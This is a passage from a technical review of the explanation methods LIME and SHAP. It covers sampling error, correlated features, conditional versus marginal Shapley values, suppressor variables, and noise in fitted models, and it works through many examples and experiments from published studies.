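Users can also estimate when to stop sampling. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) recommends continuing until the largest standard deviation of any feature's estimated score is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The *shapr* (2025) software adds coalitions in rounds and estimates the remaining error by resampling. If only the top k features matter, *SHAP@k* (2023) aims to identify them approximately correctly with a specified probability.

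### Errors that remain with unlimited samples

The switching function from the first section has only pairwise interactions, each involving X6. Averaging over one feature order and its reverse therefore gives the exact SHAP scores, but these still rank the inactive X3 above the active X1. A stopping rule would classify the estimate as converged despite this misranking.

LIME's scores for the product X1X2 combine both kinds of error. With 100 columns, the coefficients of X1 and X2 are 0.009, and with 5,000 samples, every coefficient has a sampling error of about 0.028. The AUROC for separating the two signal features from the 98 noise features is therefore about 0.52, barely better than guessing. With 460,000 samples, it would rise to about 0.97.

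The coefficients of X1 and X2 would stay at 0.009. A third feature that changed the output by only 0.02 would still rank above them, although changing the sign of either X1 or X2 moves the output by 2. Only a narrower kernel would increase their coefficients, and raising them to 1 would reduce the effective sample size by a fifth for each column, leaving practically no effective samples with 100 columns.

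### Scoring pairs of features

Interaction indices score groups of features, usually pairs, as well as single features. The score for a pair is the change in expected output when both features are revealed, minus the changes from revealing each one alone. If there are other features, the index averages this difference over coalitions of them. At (1, 1), the pair score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the product f and 1 − ½ − ½ = 0 for the additive function g, so it distinguishes two functions with identical SHAP scores.

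Pair scores also resolve the problem with X3 in the switching function. Splitting that function into single and joint effects at the usual point gives:

| Feature | Effect alone | Joint effect with X6 | Total | Ordinary SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (active) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| X2 (active) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| X3 (inactive) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| X4 (inactive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

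An ordinary SHAP score includes only half of the joint effect, and the other half goes to X6. Counting the whole joint effect shows that X6 exactly cancels the contribution of X3, and the totals for X1 and X2 match what each adds to the output.

Scoring pairs of features takes more numbers, since there are 45 pairs for 10 features, 190 for 20 and 435 for 30. A pair index also represents larger interactions poorly. For X1X2X3 at (1, 1, 1), the pair score of X1 and X2 is 0 while X3 is hidden and 1 once it is revealed, which averages to ½. The other two pairs also get ½, and the three scores don't show that the effect needs all three features. Carmichael and Scheirer cite experiments by Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), who could estimate two-way effects precisely from Shapley values with interaction terms but could only detect higher-order effects, not estimate them precisely.

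## Correlated features and the choice of background data

Most of the simulated tests so far used independent features, but features in real data are rarely independent. Taller people, for example, tend to weigh more. Correlation makes many perturbed inputs unrealistic and makes it unclear which of several related features should get credit.

### Inputs that never occur

Suppose X1 and X2 both follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. In rows where X1 is 2, X2 averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. For the coalition that contains only X1, marginal SHAP keeps X1 at 2 and draws X2 independently from random background rows, where it averages 0. About 83% of the resulting inputs have an X2 more than two standard deviations from 1.8, compared with 5% of real rows in which X1 is 2. LIME also draws features independently. With binning off, 53% of its samples have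 a larger gap between X1 and X2 than 95% of real rows do. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) warn users about this problem with both methods in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*.

The fitted model returns an output for these inputs, but no training or test row has ever checked it. To see how much this can matter, let X2 be an exact copy of X1 and compare two models:

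f = X1 and g = X1 + X2(X1 − X2)

The extra term in g is zero whenever the columns agree, so the two models make the same prediction for every row that can occur and would perform identically on any test set. When both features are 2, marginal SHAP gives X1 and X2 scores of 2 and 0 for f, but 3.5 and −1.5 for g. The difference comes entirely from impossible inputs such as X1 = 2 and X2 = −1, where f outputs 2 and g outputs −1. The scores for g are correct for g as a mathematical function, but their difference from the scores for f does not reflect any difference in how the models treat real rows.

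### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs by drawing the hidden features from rows that are compatible with the revealed ones. This has a side effect, which already appears in the model f = X1. Let X1 and X2 again be standard normal, now with correlation ρ. Given X2 = x2, the expected value of X1 is ρx2, so the coalitions have these values:

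| Features revealed | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | x1 | x1 |
| X2 | 0 | ρx2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives X2 a marginal score of 0 and a conditional score of ρx2/2. X1 has a marginal score of x1 and a conditional score of x1 − ρx2/2, so the total is x1 in both cases.

With ρ = 0.8, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the conditional scores are 0.2 for X1 and 0.8 for X2. X2, which the model never uses, gets four times as much credit as X1, the only feature it does use. X2 outranks X1 whenever x1 lies between zero and ρx2, which happens in about 30% of rows at this correlation. If the outcome also depends only on X1, the AUROC averaged over rows is 0.70 for conditional scores and 1 for marginal scores.

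This doesn't violate the dummy axiom used in the Shapley formula, because revealing X2 does change the value of a coalition. It violates a stricter version, proposed by Sundararajan and Najmi, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* compares the two approaches and includes an example with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model. Its marginal score was zero, but it received conditional credit, and the scores of the other features shrank to offset this. Adding an unused feature to the explanation can therefore change the conditional scores of the other features.

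A lender may remove a sensitive feature from its model while the remaining columns still carry most of the same information. Conditional values can reveal this, but so can a simple correlation analysis, as the paper notes.

### Which version to prefer

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that using conditional values confuses association with causation, and recommend marginal values for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite position for risk management. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their objection, which is that marginal values depend on the model's output at points that never occur in the data, and this can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. For example, if the model is 10X1 − 9X2 and the two features are copies that both equal 2, the output is 2. The marginal scores are 20 and −18, while the conditional scores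 are 1 and 1.

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment for users who want to learn about the model and another for users who want to learn about the world.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten with their averages, starting at the top. The predicted risk fell much more under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one. This was almost certain in advance. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score equals its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's log odds of default fall when the average replaces the feature, so no other ranking could lower them faster. The experiment does confirm that conditional scores can direct an applicant to features that the model ignores.

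In the second experiment, the signal features were known. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by their average absolute SHAP value over many patients. Both versions of SHAP beat a random ranking, but at every cutoff the conditional ranking included more of the 40 true genes than the other version's.

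The lasso probably explains why. When several genes carry nearly the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the others. If it keeps X2 although the response depends on X1, marginal SHAP correctly gives X1 a score of zero, because the model doesn't use X1. Conditional SHAP gives X1 a score of ρx1/2, which lifts it above genes unrelated to either. But X2 still has the larger average score, so conditional SHAP doesn't correct the selection of the wrong gene.

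Changing the model worked about as well. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, and marginal SHAP then recovered more of the true genes than it had with the lasso. This suggests that the lasso's choice between similar genes had caused many of the misses. (A random forest can also learn to use a correlated noise feature, which is a matter for the next section.)

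### What conditional values cost

The elastic net took seconds to tune and fit. Estimating the conditional values for the lasso took six hours on a 2018 laptop, with only 1,000 sampled coalitions. This was a relatively easy case because the model was linear and Chen and colleagues assumed normally distributed features. Even then, an exact calculation needs a matrix inversion for each coalition. Their method does this slow step once and reuses the result for every row. In a separate simulation with three features, the estimates converged more slowly when correlations were higher.

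Conditional values also require an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Looking up matching rows rarely works, because even a large table may contain no row with the same combination of values. Aas and colleagues instead draw the hidden features from a multivariate normal distribution, an empirical distribution, or a Gaussian copula, which allows individual features to be non-normal. Frye and colleagues train a neural network to do this.

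An error in this estimate directly affects the scores. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent, but the user estimates their correlation from 100 rows and is off by about 0.1, which is typical for that sample size. For the model f = X1 and a row with x2 = 2, this error gives X2 a score of about 0.1 in absolute value, although X2 has no connection to the model or the outcome. Marginal SHAP isn't subject to this error because it doesn't estimate correlations.

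Restricting the background data is a compromise that takes less work. Suppose f = X1 again, with ρ = 0.8, and the row to explain is x1 = 1, x2 = 2. With all rows as background, X1 has a marginal score of 1, because its average is 0. If the background contains only rows with X2 close to 2, the average of X1 is 1.6 and its score becomes −0.6. Both scores are right, because the prediction is above the average for all rows and below the average for rows with a similar X2. Readers therefore need a description of the background data to interpret even the sign of a SHAP score. X2 gets zero both times, and the restricted background produces realistic combinations. But only about 2% of rows have an X2 between 1.8 and 2.2, so a table of 1,000 rows leaves about 22 for the background.

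### Redundant features and a test with an algorithmic agent

If X2 is an exact copy of the signal feature X1, a model can use X1, X2 or half of each and predict equally well. When both features equal 2, the marginal SHAP values of X1 and X2 are 2 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 2 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the third. LIME's slopes follow the same pattern. The signal feature's score can halve or drop to zero depending on how training divided the weight, even though the data-generating process is the same. The conditional SHAP values are 1 and 1 for all three models.

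Something similar may happen with less extreme correlations. Salih and colleagues trained four kinds of model to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten features for 1,500 members of the UK Biobank, a large health study. The models had comparable accuracy, but SHAP ranked the features differently in each. Body mass index came third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. When LIME explained the predictions for one person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Correlations among many of the features may explain these differences, but different kinds of model can disagree for other reasons, and nobody knows the true ranking.

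Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, asked whether explanations contain enough information to reveal two faults in training data, redundant features and badly filled missing values. In an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, three of eleven data scientists noticed redundant features while exploring a model with SHAP and another tool, and four noticed the missing values.

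The simulated test replaces the data scientist with an algorithmic agent, a second machine-learning model. The experimenters draw many samples from one table and insert the fault into about half of them. They train a model on each sample and explain a set of its predictions. The agent receives the inputs, predictions and explanations from some of these models, along with the correct answers, and learns to recognise the fault. The experimenters then test it on models it hasn't seen, where guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

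This design measures whether the explanations change in a recognisable way when the fault is present. It doesn't require the right features to rank high. With a redundant feature, for example, the agent could learn that the scores of two columns shrink together without knowing which column produces the outcome. An explainer could also do well if it attributed the outcome to the wrong column whenever the fault was present, and only then.

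For the missing-values fault, Chen, Johnson and colleagues replaced the age of 10% of the adults who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. The agent's accuracy depended on how many explained predictions it received from each model:

| Information given to the agent | 1 prediction | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% |
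| Predictions without explanations | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% |

LIME's explanations added little to what the predictions alone showed. If the experiment used LIME's default bins, they could explain this, because a bin pools everyone in a range of ages, while the fault affects people recorded as exactly 38. SHAP scores each age separately, so a plot of many scores can show a spike at 38. People did worse than the agent, but they also did better with SHAP than with LIME. Online workers who saw plots for 1,000 predictions were right 67% of the time with SHAP and 48% with LIME, with 20 workers in each group.

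The order reversed when the agent had to say whether increasing one feature would raise the output. The models had two features and a saddle-shaped output. With 1,000 training examples, the agent was right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% without an explanation. This fits the earlier theoretical result that a SHAP score at a single input needn't indicate the direction of the model's local slope.

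### A feature that cancels noise

A suppressor is harder to judge than a duplicate because it has no correlation with the outcome. Suppose the outcome S is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor records X1 = S + D, where D is a standard normal disturbance. A second sensor, the suppressor, records only the disturbance, X2 = D.

X2 is independent of S, and a prediction from X2 alone is right half of the time. The sign of X1 is right 84% of the time. X1 − X2 equals S exactly, so its sign is always right, and the best model has to use X2. In the table below, each pair gives the score of X1 followed by the score of X2. The outcome is 1 in both rows.

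| Method | X1 = 3, X2 = 2 | X1 = −0.5, X2 = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME without bins or ridge penalty | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Marginal SHAP | 3 and −2 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.998 and 0.002 | 0.27 and 0.73 |

Conditional SHAP gives X2 no credit when X2 is added first, because the disturbance alone doesn't help to predict S. When X2 is added second, its credit depends on how misleading X1 was. If X1 is 3, S is already almost certain to be 1, so adding X2 changes the prediction little. X2 gets more credit when X1 is −0.5, because X1 alone then suggests the wrong outcome and adding X2 corrects the prediction.

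The suppressor outranks X1 in 31% of all rows with marginal SHAP and in 16% with conditional SHAP. Conditional SHAP values are often described as "true to the data", which can be misleading here because they still assign importance to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a more general version. Both sensors have normally distributed disturbances, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, but only X1 also contains the outcome. The best linear model's weight on X2 is −c s₁/s₂ times its weight on X1. If c is zero, X2 gets no weight and no credit. At one of the plotted settings, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size. At other settings the weight on X2, the suppressor, is more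 than twice as large as the weight on X1, so keeping only the highest-ranked features wouldn't remove it.

They prove that marginal and conditional SHAP both credit X2 whenever c isn't zero. For LIME, they rely on Garreau and von Luxburg's result for linear models, though the size of the suppressor's score will vary when LIME uses bins. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found, in a simulation with 64 features, that LIME and SHAP failed to reject suppressors as unimportant.

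Some methods do give X2 zero. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The output of X1 − X2 is S, which has no covariance with D. But Pattern fails on the product X1 × X2 from the previous section, where each feature is 1 or −1. Neither feature covaries with the product, so Pattern would give both signal features zero too. Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance has the same limitation, because it requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the outcome on its own. They studied only a linear problem and left interactions to future work.

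### Suppressors in nonlinear models and images

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses an example in which the outcome is the sign of S₁ × S₂ and the features are X1 = S₁ + D, X2 = S₂ − D and X3 = D. X3 is a suppressor because it contains only the disturbance D. The best model computes (X1 − X3)(X2 + X3), which removes D from both signals. Its slopes are S₂ for X1, S₁ for X2 and S₁ − S₂ for X3, so X3 has the steepest slope when S₁ and S₂ have opposite signs, which happens in half of all rows. In a simulation with 2,500 rows, LIME and Kernel SHAP both assigned substantial importance to X3.

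The proposed remedy, PatternLocal, starts with the LIME or Kernel SHAP surrogate and applies Pattern near the explained row. It scores each feature by the feature's covariance with the surrogate's output across real rows, weighting nearby rows more heavily. In the simulation, PatternLocal gave X3 almost no credit.

The proof that X3 gets exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving nearby rows more weight changes those covariances. In the linear example, with S also normal and a Gaussian kernel of width h around the explained row, the suppressor's score would be 1/(1 + h²) of the signal feature's, which is half at a width of 1 and a fifth at a width of 2. PatternLocal therefore needs a wide kernel to remove suppressors fully, which makes the explanation less local.

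*XAI-TRIS* (2023), by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, extends the test to images. The version that Gjølbye and colleagues used has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, each with one or two small block shapes on a noisy background. In the linear task, the kind of shape determines the class. In the XOR task, both shapes are present and the class depends on whether their signs match. In the third task, the shapes also vary in position and rotation. The correct answer for each image is the pixels that belong to the shapes.

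The background is either independent noise for every pixel or smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a shape contains information about the noise inside it. A network can subtract that noise, as the linear model subtracts X2. Independent noise creates no such suppressors, so it serves as a control in which any credit outside the shapes must have another cause.

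According to Gjølbye and colleagues, the original benchmark found that simple edge-detection filters, which never query the model, could outperform more advanced explanation methods when suppressors were present. In their own tests, PatternLocal clearly beat LIME and GradientShap, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on the XOR task and on moving shapes with independent noise. On moving shapes with smoothed noise, it still beat them but did no better than the edge filters, which benefit from the shapes' sharp outlines. PatternLocal also had an advantage that real users wouldn't have, because the experimenters tuned the methods on images with known answers and PatternLocal had four settings to tune, compared with LIME's one.

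They also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions. The first measure below is how far the credit would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. The second is the share of credit that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Distance | Credit outside the lesions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% |
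| GradientShap | 0.102 | 89.8% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 95.6% |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.137 | 95.0% |

LIME did worse than filters that don't use the model at all, and PatternLocal did only slightly better than LIME. Suppressors are only part of the reason. LIME and PatternLocal scored groups of neighbouring pixels, so they couldn't follow the outline of a lesion, and small scores across the whole scan add up. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the groups with scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the shortest distance of all the methods, while LIME got worse.

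### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that crediting suppressors makes explanations unfit for many of their intended uses. Changing a suppressor can alter the prediction without altering the actual outcome, so a doctor who treated it would achieve nothing. Similarly, an audit for discrimination could wrongly treat a high score for a protected attribute as evidence of bias, when the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features.

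Someone responsible for the model, by contrast, needs an explanation that gives X2 credit. If the second sensor fails and returns random readings from the same distribution, the accuracy of X1 − X2 drops from 100% to 76%, which is worse than using X1 alone. An explanation that gave X2 zero would hide this dependence. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues hold that an explanation should report whatever the model relies on, which also requires giving X2 credit.

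Simulated data can't settle whether X2 is a signal feature without an assumption about how the outcome arises. In the suppressor example, S is generated first and the sensors then record it. Now suppose a different experimenter draws X1 and X2 from the same joint distribution and computes the outcome as Y = X1 − X2. Every row has the same probability as before, and any model trained on the data would be the same. But changing X2 would now change Y, so X2 is a signal feature. LIME and SHAP would return the same scores in both cases, but the first experimenter would count the credit for X2 as a false positive and the second would count it as a success.

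## Noise, small samples and errors in the fitted model

The suppressor examples assumed the best possible model. A model trained on a few hundred noisy rows usually gives some weight to features unrelated to the outcome and too little weight to some that are related to it. LIME and SHAP reproduce these errors more closely when they describe the model more accurately.

### How a model picks up false features

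Suppose the outcome is the sum of five independent signal features plus noise, and the fitted model is an ordinary linear regression. With unlimited data, each signal feature would get a slope of 1 and each noise feature a slope of 0. In a finite sample, noise features correlate slightly with the outcome by chance, which gives them small slopes. The table shows how this affects the ranking when the features are normally distributed with equal spread. The figures are approximate calculations, not published results. The signal share is the fraction of the outcome's variation that comes from the five signal features.

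| Rows | Signal share | Typical slope of a noise feature | AUROC when ranking by slope | AUROC when ranking by exact SHAP scores, row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The last column is lower because a signal feature that happens to be near its average gets a small SHAP score in that row, and a noise feature far from its average can overtake it. If the noise feature's slope is a fraction t of the signal feature's, the signal feature has the larger score in

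1 − (2/π) arctan(t)

of all rows. For t = ¼ this is 84%. Averaging the absolute scores over many rows removes the problem, because the averages are proportional to the slopes. LIME without bins ranks by slope in the first place. So a single SHAP explanation is a good deal more sensitive to fitting errors than a SHAP summary of the whole dataset.

Unlike errors of this kind, errors in measuring the features don't shrink as the sample grows. Suppose the outcome equals X1, but an instrument records X1 with an error that has the same variance as X1. X2 has a correlation of 0.8 with the true X1 and has no effect on the outcome. The best linear model puts a weight of 0.26 on the recorded X1 and 0.59 on X2, however many rows there are. X2's mean absolute SHAP value is then about 1.6 times that of the recorded X1. If X1 is missing from the table, X2 gets a weight of 0.8 and receives all the attribution.

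Near-duplicate features are hard to tell apart even when every feature is measured perfectly. If X2 has a correlation of 0.99 with the signal feature X1, and X1 accounts for 10% of the variation in the outcome, a model that uses X2 in place of X1 has an R² of 0.098 instead of 0.100. With 250 rows, a regression on both features estimates the weight of X1 with a standard error 1.35 times the weight itself. Reducing the standard error to half the weight would take about 1,800 rows.

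A gap in the training data can hide a signal feature completely. If the running example's training rows all had X6 below zero, a model could learn only X1 + X2. LIME and SHAP would correctly show that this model ignores X3 and X4. For a new row with X6 = 0.5, they would attribute the prediction to X1 and X2, although the true rule uses X3 + X4 there.

### Real columns with simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues used the design outlined in the first section to test how noise and sample size affect random forests. The columns came from twelve public datasets with between 15 and 81 features, six with a numerical outcome and six with categories. One of three formulas replaced the real outcomes:

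| Formula | Signal features | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | The sum of the five features |
| Interaction | 10 | The sum of five features, plus five products that each pair one of them with a new feature |
| Linear plus "locally spiky sparse" | 10 | The sum of five features, plus 1 for each of five pairs in which both features are above zero |

Biologists use the last kind of rule in genomics, where an effect may appear only if two quantities both pass a threshold. For numerical outcomes, the signal share was 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8. For categorical outcomes, the formula set the probability of each label through a logistic curve, and the experimenters then flipped 0%, 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels. Samples had 300, 500 or 1,000 rows, and each setting had 30 runs.

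Liang and colleagues explained the forests with four methods: LIME, TreeSHAP, Local MDI and their own Local MDI+. Local MDI follows a row down each tree and credits each feature with the error reduction at its splits along that path. Local MDI+ had the highest AUROC in most settings, and its lead held across datasets and sample sizes. On the interaction formula, however, they call it only "competitive" in the appendix, with a clear advantage when the signal share is low. They plot the AUROC values without listing them, so the size of the gaps is hard to state.

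The explainers never ran on the formulas that generated the data, so the results don't show how many of the errors came from the forests. But TreeSHAP assigns importance to a noise feature only if the forest has used it, so its high-noise results at least partly reflect errors in the forests.

A smaller simulation in the same paper had 2,000 rows, ten independent features and almost no noise. The outcome was the sign of a weighted sum, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the first five features and zero on the rest. Liang and colleagues fitted a forest to half of the rows. For each test row, they then found the training row with a different label and the most similar feature scores. With every explanation method, the matched rows were closest on the strongest signal feature, next closest on the second strongest, and so on. Matching on the raw data instead gave rows that were closer on the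 noise features. All the methods' scores, including those from LIME and TreeSHAP, evidently reflected the right features when the forest had enough clean data.

### When independent noise outranks the signal

The hardest test combines all these problems. Liang and colleagues drew 250 rows of 100 normally distributed features. Every pair among the first 50 features has the same correlation, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.99. The other 50 are independent of all other features and of the outcome. Six of the correlated features produce the outcome through the third formula, with a signal share of only 0.1. For each method, they separately averaged the ranks of the six signal features, the 44 correlated noise features and the 50 independent noise features over 50 runs.

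Under strong correlation, LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI all ranked the independent noise features above the signal features. This is a worse error than failing to distinguish between near-duplicate features, because the noise features had no connection to the outcome or to any other feature.

Liang and colleagues point to a known bias in how trees choose splits. When several features carry the same information, a tree tends to use one of them for an early split, after which the others add little. A hundred trees spread these early splits over 50 similar features, so each feature in the block gets only a small share of the credit.

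Late splits add to the problem. A tree with 250 rows and at least five rows per leaf can make up to 49 splits, and with so weak a signal most of them fit noise. Suppose the block consisted of exact copies of one feature. The forest considers about a third of the features at each split, or on average 16 or 17 independent features and as many copies. Each independent feature has a separate chance of fitting the noise best, while all the copies together have one. At a split where no signal remains, the forest would choose a given independent feature about 16 times as often as a given feature from the block. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it would explain how features with no signal at all could rank above those in the block.

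Local MDI+ was the only method that still ranked the signal features first at every correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, its lead over the correlated noise features must have been slight, because the two groups are almost indistinguishable in the data. By a rough calculation, the standard error of one signal feature's separate effect is at least eight times the effect itself. Local MDI+ can still rank the signal and correlated noise features, as a block, above the independent noise features.

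### What Local MDI+ explains

Local MDI+ builds on the fact that a decision tree can be written as a linear regression with one column for each split. If a split sends six rows to the left and four to the right, its column contains 0.82 for the six, −1.22 for the four and 0 for every row that never reached the split. Regressing the outcome on all these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. The ordinary importance of a feature in a tree is proportional to the R² of a regression on that feature's columns alone.

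That R² comes from the rows that trained the tree, so it rewards features that merely fitted noise. Local MDI+ makes three changes. It also uses the rows that the tree left out of its random training sample. It adds the original feature as a column, since a tree needs many steps to imitate a straight line. And it replaces the ordinary regression with an elastic net, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. A feature's score for a given row is then

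score of feature k = Σ (coefficient × value in this row), summed over the columns that belong to k

A feature gets zero from any tree that never splits on it. The method averages the scores over all the trees.

Local MDI+ fits its elastic net to the outcomes rather than the forest's predictions, so in effect it explains a second model built from the forest's splits. If the forest has used a noise feature by accident, the elastic net can drop it, which makes the explanation more accurate about the data but less accurate about the forest. LIME and TreeSHAP can't make this correction. The comparison is a fair test of how well each method finds signal features, but not of how well it explains a forest, because a perfect explanation of the forest could score lower.

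The comparison also favors the method of Liang and colleagues, who designed it and ran the tests. All three formulas contain a plain sum of features, which the added columns can represent directly. The baselines omit an obvious competitor, an elastic net fitted to the original table.

Liang and colleagues removed the three changes one at a time, using the real outcomes. In the feature-selection test, they kept only the top-scoring features in each training row, replaced the rest with averages, trained a new forest on the result and measured how well it predicted the original test rows. In the stability test, they trained five forests with different random seeds and counted how many different features reached the top. The table gives each version's average rank against LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

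| Version of Local MDI+ | Feature selection, top 10% | Stability, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three changes | 2.50 | 3.08 |
| With the left-out rows | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| With the original features as well | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| With the elastic net as well | 1.25 | 1.17 |

Most of the gain in stability comes from the original features. The elastic net adds less than one might expect, although the versions without it also regress on the outcomes.

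In the full feature-selection test with the top 10% retained, the average ranks over the twelve datasets were 1.25 for Local MDI+, 2.17 for LIME, 2.83 for TreeSHAP and 3.75 for Local MDI. Local MDI+ was also well ahead of LIME and TreeSHAP when gradient boosting replaced the forests. These rankings don't show which method found the true features. The test also trains a forest on rows in which 90% of the values are averages, then evaluates it on ordinary rows. On a dataset about wave energy, features chosen by TreeSHAP produced an R² of −0.19, worse than predicting the average every time, compared with 0.72 for Local MDI+. Some of TreeSHAP's poor result may come from the mismatch between the training and test rows.

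The stability results are more informative about model error. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, so when its top features change with the seed, the forests have changed. LIME was less stable than TreeSHAP on average in these tests, presumably because LIME adds its own sampling noise to the variation between forests.

Liang and colleagues also tried Local MDI+ in two applications. On all six classification datasets, it led to closer counterfactuals (similar training rows with a different predicted label) than the other methods. Grouping Miami houses by their Local MDI+ scores and fitting a separate linear regression to each group reduced the error by 40% compared with one regression for all houses. With 81 features and 100 trees of limited depth, Local MDI+ took 0.045 seconds per row, compared with 0.009 for TreeSHAP and 0.235 for LIME.

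### Noisy inputs in a simulated steel furnace

A random forest's errors are hard to see directly. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) simulated an electric arc furnace, which melts steel with an electric current, and recorded the share of carbon in the finished steel. The inputs included the power of the arc and the rates at which operators add oxygen, carbon and other materials. Because the simulation is differentiable, they could calculate the true effect of a small change in each input on the carbon content at every point. The dataset had about 10,000 rows. A second, much simpler test used a random quadratic formula with two features and 5,000 rows.

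Kantz and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the training inputs, scaled to each feature's range, and left the test rows clean. This is the measurement problem described above, which more rows don't fix. On the quadratic formula, they trained a linear regression, a set of four small neural networks and LightGBM, a form of boosted trees. They repeated every experiment 50 times. The main furnace results are for LightGBM.

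As the noise increased, the models predicted less well and explanations based on their slopes got worse. Averaging the slopes over neighbouring rows worked better than using a single slope, particularly for LightGBM, whose output moves in steps. On the furnace data, LightGBM's slope-based explanations improved at first when the training inputs became slightly noisy, and Kantz and colleagues suggest that a little noise smooths the fitted model. As long as LightGBM predicted well, the quality of its explanations stayed fairly constant.

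LIME and SHAP did badly on both datasets, even without noise, but these results are weak evidence about either method. The scoring procedure multiplies each explanation by the feature values, rescales the results within each row to run from 0 to 1, and compares them with the true slopes, which are multiplied and rescaled in the same way. Multiplying by the feature value makes sense for a slope, but a SHAP score already includes the feature's distance from its average, so the procedure counts the value twice.

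For a perfect model of f = x1 + x2, where both features average zero, the true slopes are 1 and 1. In the row (2, −3), multiplying the slopes by the feature values gives a reference of 2 and −3, so x1 ranks first. The exact SHAP scores are also 2 and −3, but the measure multiplies them by the values again, which gives 4 and 9 and ranks x2 first. With two features, the rescaling keeps only their order, so this exact explanation gets the lowest possible score, 0. Over all rows, the order agrees half of the time, no better than guessing. LIME's default bins lead to the same result for this function, because the coefficients turn negative when a value is below average. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure partly favours slope-based methods, and this could account for much of the difference on their two-feature test.

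The furnace results are better evidence of how input noise affects a model's slopes than of how well LIME and SHAP perform when the inputs are noisy.

### Omitted variables and shifted data

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues damaged simulated training data in four controlled ways. The data has 20,000 rows with two numerical features, L and C, a yes-or-no outcome and a label A for a group attribute such as gender. C affects the outcome directly and through L. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network, then applied LIME without binning the features.

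The fidelity gap is how much more often LIME's surrogate agrees with the model's predictions in one group than in the other. It measures how evenly LIME describes the model, so it doesn't show directly whether LIME named the right features. The table gives the gap in percentage points as each problem gets worse. The models in the first three rows did not receive the group label.

| Problem in the training data | Logistic regression | Neural network |
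|---|---|---|
| One group's share of the rows falls from 50% to 5% | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| One group's rows cover 20% of the range of L instead of 100% | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.18 → 0.84 |
| The effect of L differs between the groups, moderately → strongly | 0.09 → 0.04 | 3.70 → 27.63 |
| C is missing, and its direct effect rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.27 → 1.55 |

When C was available, the neural network's gap at the strongest effect was only 0.09. So leaving out an important variable can make LIME's explanations of a flexible model less even, but having few rows from one group had almost no effect by itself.

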